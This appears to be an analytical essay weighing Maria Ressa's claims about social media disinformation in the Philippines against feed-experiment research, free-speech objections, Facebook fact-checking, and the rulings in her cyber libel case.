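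Ong and Ressa disagree less than his essay implies. He told Hendrix he did not think the Marcos family's rehabilitation could have happened without social media, and the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ 2022) reported his view that pro-Marcos disinformation had shaped the election. This is close to Ressa's "partly", though Ong gives a different account of how it happened.

His criticism applies better to her vocabulary. At the *Atlantic* event she spoke of "a virus of lies" and said lies "capture your amygdala", the part of the brain that processes fear, more easily than facts do. A virus infects people regardless of what they want, so the metaphor doesn't fit Luz, who wanted the kind of strong leader the posts offered.

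### Whether lies spread faster

The usual evidence for Ressa's claim that lies outrun facts is a 2018 study of Twitter from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The spread of true and false news online*, by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, followed about 126,000 cascades (chains of retweets starting from a single post) between 2006 and 2017. Fact-checking organisations had already rated the stories true or false. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The popular claim that lies travel six times faster comes from this last finding.

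Rappler said the study found that "lies laced with hate and anger" spread faster, but the study associated replies to false stories with fear, disgust and surprise. It also provides little evidence about ranking software. Twitter showed posts mainly in chronological order for most of the years studied, and the researchers found that bots spread true and false stories about equally. False stories spread faster because people chose to retweet them, though the retweet button that made this so easy is part of the platform's design.

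In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander reanalysed the same data and found almost no difference in how true and false stories spread when they compared cascades of the same size. False stories had appeared to spread through longer and more branching chains mostly because they produced larger cascades, which tend to have such chains whether the story is true or false. The reanalysis is therefore consistent with Ressa's basic point for this sample of Twitter stories, but it suggests that false stories spread in much the same way as true ones and are only slightly more contagious.

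### Experiments that change the feed

Ressa's claim about design concerns what the software does to people, so the best way to test it is to change the software for some users and not others. Academic researchers worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to do this around the 2020 US election.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For about three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. These users saw more material from untrustworthy sources, though they should have seen less if ranking promotes lies. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, which fits Ressa's point about anger. They spent much less time on the platforms, and their political attitudes did not measurably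 change.

The finding about untrustworthy sources may not hold in ordinary times. Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment. The ranked feed therefore probably contained less misinformation than usual.

Other experiments from the same project also found little change in attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues, 2023) reports that cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on polarisation or belief in false claims. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues, 2024), researchers paid people to leave the platforms for six weeks, and polarisation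 barely changed. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of proof the team had set in advance. An effect that small could decide a close election, but the 2022 Philippine election was not close.

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (*Nature*, 2024), Budak, Nyhan, Rothschild and colleagues reviewed the wider research and argued that journalists and public intellectuals overstate how much false content the average person sees, how far algorithms are to blame, and how much social media causes problems such as polarisation. Exposure to false content is concentrated in a small group who seek it out. Their review is the most direct scientific challenge to Ressa's general account, but they still want platforms held accountable for what that group sees. They also warn that harms may be worse outside the United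 States and Western Europe, where there is much less research.

Newer studies of Twitter, now called X, have found larger effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts the ranking software chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. Anger appeared in 62% of the political posts the software chose, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. This is some of the best evidence for Ressa's claim that platform design favours anger, though it does not show that the design favours lies.

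In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US campaign. After ten days, people shown more of these posts felt about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those shown fewer felt about two points warmer.

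The result most useful to Ressa comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), in which Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on some issues, including the criminal investigations into Trump. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move back, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch.

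This weakens the conclusion many people drew from the 2020 experiments, which mostly took something away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. If a ranked feed changes people partly by changing whom they follow, switching it off years later may not reveal the effect.

### How far American results carry over

Nearly every Filipino internet user has a Facebook account, and in 2021 Filipinos spent an average of 4 hours and 15 minutes a day on social media, the most in the world, according to figures Cabañes and Santiago cite. Philippine parties are weak, which leaves more room for a campaign to build or destroy an image than in the United States, where people in 2020 had strong party loyalties and firm opinions of both candidates. These differences suggest that effects could be larger in the Philippines, and Meta's emergency measures in 2020 make the American results an even less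 certain guide.

But Filipino voters have their own attachments to regions, languages and families, and some of these predicted votes well in the 2022 survey. The studies of X are also hard to apply to the Philippines, where X is used much less than Facebook.

An experiment in Brazil is a closer comparison in some respects. Ventura, Majumdar, Nagler and Tucker (2025), in *Misinformation beyond traditional feeds*, asked WhatsApp users to stop automatically downloading images and videos before the 2022 election. Participants saw fewer false rumours, but their beliefs did not become measurably more accurate and they were no less polarised. Because WhatsApp has no ranked feed, the experiment tests exposure to rumours, not the design Ressa blames. A large feed experiment on Facebook in the Philippines would be much more informative than any of these studies.

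### Ressa's answers, and some she could give

Ressa answers the charge of exaggeration mostly by qualifying her claims with the word "partly". According to the Inquirer column, she, like Ong, disavows the "maximalist" view that disinformation alone decides elections. Her claim in The Hague that the drug war could not have reached its scale without online operations is harder to reconcile with that more modest position.

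She also argues that people look for the harm in the wrong place. At the *Atlantic* event, she compared debates about content moderation to studying a test tube of water from a polluted river while ignoring the source of the pollution. She locates that source in the software that decides what spreads and, further upstream, in the collection of personal data to target people. This is a fair answer to anyone who judges the platforms only by the number of false posts, but a weaker one to the 2020 experiments, which changed the ranking itself. She does not name Ong or Budak and colleagues in any of these remarks.

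A better defence is that the harm builds up slowly. Ressa has hinted at this, when she spoke of pounding a message and when she called the threat "insidious" in a lecture in December 2021. The media scholar Cherian George, responding to that lecture, made the idea explicit, comparing the threat to climate change and describing a "drip-drip of disinformation" that people fail to notice. An experiment lasting ten days or three months could easily miss such damage.

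A defender of Ressa could add that these experiments compare people who live in the same society. If social media changes how politicians campaign or what television covers, it affects the control group too, and comparing the groups will not reveal that effect.

Both arguments explain why an effect might go undetected, but neither is evidence that the effect exists. Studies of whole regions over many years can provide better evidence. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), compared regions of 116 countries as fast mobile internet arrived between 2008 and 2017. Confidence in government fell where the internet was uncensored, and in Europe populist parties gained votes. This supports the idea that online media can change politics on a scale that short experiments miss. But confidence fell partly because people learned about real corruption, and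 the study could not separate the effect of lies or ranking software from the effect of being online.

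## Whether fighting disinformation leads to censorship

Ressa wants governments to regulate the platforms, and doubts about how much platforms change votes weaken her case. Free-speech advocates worry instead that whoever gets the power to fight disinformation will use it against lawful speech.

One version of this objection is that "disinformation" has no fixed boundary, so officials can stretch it to cover their critics. Jacob Mchangama, a Danish lawyer who founded the think tank The Future of Free Speech, places this in a longer history of what he calls "elite panic", in which a new medium lets more people speak in public and those who used to control the debate exaggerate the danger and try to restrict it. In *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019), he and Joelle Fiss counted 13 countries, including the Philippines, that had passed or proposed laws resembling Germany's 2017 law on illegal posts,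 which threatened large platforms with fines of up to 50 million euros. Mchangama is criticizing the wider movement against disinformation, not Ressa in particular, and she has faced the problem he describes, since Duterte dismissed Rappler as fake news.

Duterte's allies objected that fact-checkers are partisans with power over what others see. They said this of Rappler when Facebook took it on as a fact-checker in 2018.

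Other critics say that governments and campaigners push platforms into removing lawful posts. In a 2024 letter to Congress, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said Biden administration officials had pressed his company to take down posts about Covid-19, including jokes. Ressa also asks platforms to act against posts and accounts, though Zuckerberg was not writing about her.

### The ten-point plan

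Ressa's main reply is that she wants to regulate how platforms distribute posts and leave individual posts alone. In a June 2024 interview at a fact-checkers' conference, published by Poynter (2024), she said the issue was "what gets the widest distribution". She said she did not mind if a neighbour believed that ducks can talk, but objected when the platforms put him on the front page.

Ressa set out her proposals most fully in the plan she launched in Oslo in September 2022 with Dmitry Muratov, the Russian editor who shared her Nobel Prize. Nine other laureates signed it, according to the Nobel Peace Center's *Launched action plan to support journalism and fight disinformation*. *A 10-point plan to address our information crisis* (Ressa and Muratov, 2022) addresses three points to democratic governments, six to the European Union and one to the United Nations.

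| Point | Request | Effect on speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public human rights assessments of tech companies, and openness about moderation and algorithms | None directly |
| 2 | Strong data protection laws | None on posts |
| 3 | Condemn attacks on the press and fund independent media | Supports speech, but someone must choose who gets the money |
| 4 | Enforce EU platform laws so that companies stop amplifying disinformation and hate | Changes what people see, partly according to content |
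| 5 | Ban advertising based on surveillance | Limits how advertisers find an audience, not what they say |
| 6 | Enforce the EU's existing privacy law | None on posts |
| 7 | Put safeguards for journalists in the EU's media freedom law | Protects speech |
| 8 | Give no organisation or person a special exemption from technology or media laws | Leaves news organisations' posts open to moderation |
| 9 | Challenge tech companies' lobbying of EU institutions | None on posts |
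| 10 | Appoint a UN envoy for journalists' safety | Protects speech |

Most of the plan fits Ressa's description of it. A ban on tracking people for advertising would apply equally to newspapers and to people who spread lies, so no official would need to decide who was lying.

Point 4 is different because a rule against amplifying disinformation requires someone to identify it, and Ressa and Muratov do not define the word. A rule that stopped platforms from ranking posts by expected engagement would be neutral about content, though it would still change what people see. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which Ressa and Muratov want enforced ambitiously, a company can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A fine that large gives a company a reason to demote doubtful posts along with false ones.

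In point 8, Ressa and Muratov oppose a proposal that EU lawmakers were then considering, to shield media companies' posts from removal by platforms. This is a surprising position for two journalists. They thought an exemption would give a "blank check" to governments that produce disinformation on an industrial scale, presumably because a state propaganda channel can also call itself a news organisation. That danger is real, but without an exemption, honest newsrooms also depend on the platforms' judgement. The EU compromised in its 2024 media freedom law, which generally requires the largest platforms to give recognised media their reasons and 24 hours to respond before suspending content for breaking platform rules.

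The plan deals with part of Mchangama's concern. Ressa and Muratov wrote that governments which exploit platforms and muzzle the press "cannot be trusted to address this crisis", and they directed their requests to "rights-respecting" democracies. But a democracy can elect a president like Duterte, who would inherit whatever powers his predecessors had created. Such a president would find it hard to use privacy laws against his critics, but could much more easily use the power to decide what counts as disinformation.

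### UNESCO and the AI red lines

Ressa spoke at a February 2023 conference in Paris held by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, where delegates discussed draft guidelines for regulating platforms. Free-expression groups, including ARTICLE 19, warned that governments with poor human rights records could cite the guidelines to justify repressive laws. The final version, published that November, replaced "regulating" in the title with "governance". Under the guidelines, platforms should check their effects on human rights and be open about moderation, and restrictions on content should comply with international human rights law. These provisions answer much of the criticism of the wording, but the guidelines are not binding and cannot stop a government from borrowing only the parts it likes.

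Ressa has also extended her argument to AI. In 2024 she told Poynter that AI-made copies of her face and voice were being used to sell cryptocurrency, and that some Philippine executives had called to ask her about it. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, she announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Its signatories named widespread disinformation among the risks, along with engineered pandemics and mass unemployment.

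Most of the suggested red lines have little to do with censorship. The most relevant is a ban on AI systems that trick people into thinking they are dealing with a human. This would cover chatbots posing as a politician's supporters, whatever opinions they expressed, so it fits Ressa's rule of regulating the method and not the message. It would not obviously cover the fake advertisements that used her face. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, objected to such efforts that week, telling the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He was objecting to global governance in general, not to Ressa's views on speech.

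### What happens to a post rated false

Rappler and VERA Files became Facebook's fact-checkers in the Philippines in April 2018. Their partnership with Facebook is a practical example of the distinction between speech and distribution.

A fact-checker picks a post, either from a queue that Facebook's software suggests or from its own monitoring, publishes an article with the evidence, and rates the post. If the rating is "false", Facebook shows the post to fewer people, adds a label that links to the article, and warns users who try to share it. The software looks for copies and treats them the same way. If an account repeatedly gets false ratings, Facebook can reduce the reach of all its posts and stop it from earning money or advertising. The post stays up, and anyone who goes to the author's page can read it.

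Rating a post false does not silence its author, but it leads Facebook to show the post to fewer people, which a newspaper article calling the post false cannot do. Authors who want to dispute a rating have to take it up with the fact-checker that gave it.

This arrangement gives the partisanship charge some force even if every rating was correct, because a fact-checker can still be unfair in what it chooses to check. Harry Roque, then Duterte's spokesman, was among those who complained that Rappler and VERA Files were biased against the president. By 2018, Rappler had spent over a year investigating pro-Duterte pages, whose owners were attacking it in return, and it now had some power over how far those pages' posts spread. To show that Rappler chose unfairly, its critics would need to compare the false claims it rated with similar ones it ignored. Facebook also exempted politicians' own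 posts from the programme, which protected the most powerful speakers.

Before the 2022 election, the government's Solicitor General asked the Supreme Court to void an agreement between Rappler and the Commission on Elections that included fact-checking, arguing that fact-checking was "prior restraint", meaning censorship before publication. This description is wrong, because fact-checkers check claims that have already been published. A better argument would have been that a state body should not pick one news company as its partner in judging what is true. Ressa told Poynter that the government was trying to make fact-checking illegal, and that the court threw the case out after some months.

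Rappler's work with other platforms in that election is harder to reconcile with Ressa's reply. She described giving TikTok and YouTube spreadsheets of "thousands of liars", along with their videos. TikTok removed 98% of the material within 36 hours. YouTube was slower, and she pressed it by saying that TikTok had already acted. She also praised YouTube for taking down lies about Ukraine. These examples involve removing content rather than changing how it is distributed. If the accounts were fake and working together, the platforms had good grounds to delete them regardless of what they posted. But Ressa called them liars, which is a judgement about content, and a company that deletes thousands of items in a day and a half cannot have examined many of them closely. This episode is better evidence for the third objection than anything in the ten-point plan.

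In the same interview she asked for lighter measures that Facebook had used around the 2020 US election. One made administrators approve each new member of a group. This slows down a group whatever its politics, and is a very good example of regulating design. Another pushed reputable news higher in the feed, which requires Facebook to decide which news is reputable.

### Meta's decision in January 2025

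On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the fact-checking programme in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created, and that Meta's moderation systems made too many mistakes and censored too much. He also described the recent elections as a cultural turning point towards free speech. Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, which do not reduce a post's reach. Users write these corrections, and the software publishes those that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

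Ressa told the news agency AFP that "extremely dangerous times" lay ahead. She said Zuckerberg was wrong to call the issue one of free speech rather than safety, and accused him of acting for profit and power. In her view, journalists follow standards that a platform without fact-checkers would lack.

Professional standards are a reason to trust fact-checkers more than anonymous users, but they don't answer the complaint about bias, because a journalist can follow the rules and still choose targets selectively. Ressa had addressed the alternative more specifically six months earlier, when she criticised Elon Musk's faith in the wisdom of crowds on X. She said that a crowd is wise only under certain conditions, including trust, and that X had become a mob. Her point has some force in a country where coordinated networks can pretend to be a crowd. Community Notes is partly designed to resist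 this, since a hundred accounts on one side cannot publish a note alone. It would be less secure against a network that ran fake accounts on both sides.

Meta and Rappler both had a financial interest in the fact-checking programme. Ending it saved Meta money and pleased an incoming president who had accused the company of censorship. Rappler was still one of Meta's paid partners in 2024, while Ressa was calling Zuckerberg a bigger dictator than Duterte. She told Poynter that she had stepped back from Rappler's editorial side in 2020 and that Gemma Mendoza dealt with Meta on fact-checking. Ressa's attacks on Zuckerberg suggest that Meta's payments did not stop her from criticising the company. The January decision applied only to the United States, so it did not in itself end Rappler's partnership.

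### The cyber libel conviction

Ressa has also been prosecuted under a law that restricts online speech. In May 2012, Rappler published an article by Reynaldo Santos Jr. about a vehicle that the businessman Wilfredo Keng had lent to the country's chief justice. The article cited an intelligence report linking Keng to illegal activities. Keng denied wrongdoing and, as VERA Files reported, said the article contained "malicious imputations of crimes".

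The article came out before the cybercrime law that covers online libel took effect. The president signed the law that September. But in February 2014, Rappler corrected one letter in a misspelt word, and prosecutors treated the corrected article as a new publication. Keng complained to investigators in 2017, and the justice department brought the charge in 2019. In June 2020, a Manila court convicted Ressa and Santos and sentenced them to a prison term of six months and one day to six years. They have remained free on bail.

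The Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in 2022 and added eight months and 20 days to the maximum sentence. That October it refused to reconsider. Rappler reported that the judges said it did not matter how small the correction was, because the same article had appeared again. They also held that Keng was not a public figure, and that online libel continues as long as the article stays up.

Ressa's libel case is a very strong example for opponents of disinformation laws. Congress set a heavier penalty for online libel, and prosecutors used the law against a news site over a story about a chief justice. The appeals court said the law's purpose was to "safeguard the right of free speech". Ressa called the ruling part of a campaign of harassment. Keng was a private complainant with a reputation to defend, so the case was not simply the government punishing a critic. However, he could have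 sued for damages without anyone facing prison.

The case also helps Ressa's side of the argument, because cyber libel law punishes an author for a statement and none of her ten points would do that. But the case shows how little protection a law's stated purpose gives once prosecutors and judges start interpreting it, and this applies to point 4 as well.

#### The appeal and the 2026 rulings

The Supreme Court had not decided Ressa's appeal by early December 2026. ICFJ's *Key Case Against Maria Ressa and Rappler Comes to an End* puts the possible sentence at six years and nine months.

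Ressa's best chance of acquittal is the time limit for bringing a cyber libel charge. The trial court had allowed 12 years, and the Court of Appeals relied on a ruling that allowed 15. On 9 March 2026, the Solicitor General's office, which normally defends convictions, asked the Supreme Court to acquit her and Santos. Manila Bulletin's *OSG asks SC to acquit Rappler's Ressa, Santos of cyber libel* (2026) reports that the office relied on a 2023 ruling that set the limit at one year. GMA News reported that, by the office's count, Keng discovered the article in 2016 and prosecutors filed the charge in early 2019, well after that limit had passed.

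A month later, on 8 April, the full Supreme Court confirmed the one-year limit by eight votes to seven. The year starts when the offended person or the authorities discover the article, not when it appears. Panganiban, a former chief justice, notes in *SC balances protection of journos, public* that the discovery date must be proved at trial. The accused man in the Supreme Court case lost on this point, but Panganiban still expects acquittals in cases filed late. If the court accepts the 2016 date, it should acquit Ressa without deciding whether the article was libellous.

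The ruling on actual malice made public in November 2026 is less likely to help Ressa. The court acquitted Jade Karla Tan, who had accused a town mayor of corruption on Facebook after a plan to open a fast-food branch fell through. Murcia (2026), in *Supreme Court Sets Higher Standard for Cyber Libel Against Public Officials*, reports that when the target is a public officer, prosecutors must prove that the author knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it and published anyway. Tan's grudge against the mayor and her failure to check her claims were not enough to prove this. Newsbytes.PH's *SC clears woman of cyber libel over Facebook posts about Quezon mayor* (2026) adds that the rule applies to statements about official conduct.

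Keng held no public office, so the Tan ruling does not directly cover him. But the standard predates that case and applies more broadly. In *Claudio Daquer, Jr. vs. People of the Philippines*, Leonen (2021) wrote for the court that prosecutors must prove actual malice when the complainant is a public figure, "particularly" a public officer. Ressa would therefore have to persuade the court that Keng was a public figure, a claim the Court of Appeals rejected. Three press-freedom groups, including CPJ, filed a brief in 2024 arguing that the lower courts had failed to apply this kind of safeguard.

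If she succeeded, the Tan ruling would be very useful to her because it holds that a failure to verify does not prove actual malice. The trial judge had faulted Rappler for not showing that it had verified the accusations against Keng. Rappler could also point out that it had relied on an intelligence report, which suggests that it believed what it published.

Neither ruling abolishes the crime. In a separate opinion in *Berteni Cataluña Causing vs. People of the Philippines*, Leonen (2026) argued that libel against public figures is "best decriminalized", because powerful people use the charge to silence critics and civil suits can protect reputations. The court leaves the decision on decriminalization to Congress.

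### Bills against fake news

Some Philippine legislators have proposed going further. A 2017 bill by Senator Joel Villanueva would have made spreading false news punishable by up to five years in prison. In 2019, Senate President Vicente Sotto proposed letting the justice department's cybercrime office order websites to correct or take down content it judged false. The same department had charged Ressa with cyber libel that February.

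Both bills give officials the power that Mchangama warns about, and both conflict with what Ressa has said about her neighbour and the talking ducks. She told Poynter she wants legislation, but her examples were laws on what companies do with data, algorithms and design. Rappler's statement after its 2022 defeat in the cyber libel case, quoted by CBS News, also objected to "the continuing criminalization of libel". It would be hard to hold that view and support prison for false news. But a senator who wants to jail people for lying can still quote the figures Ressa gave the Senate on the propaganda network and ignore her remedy.
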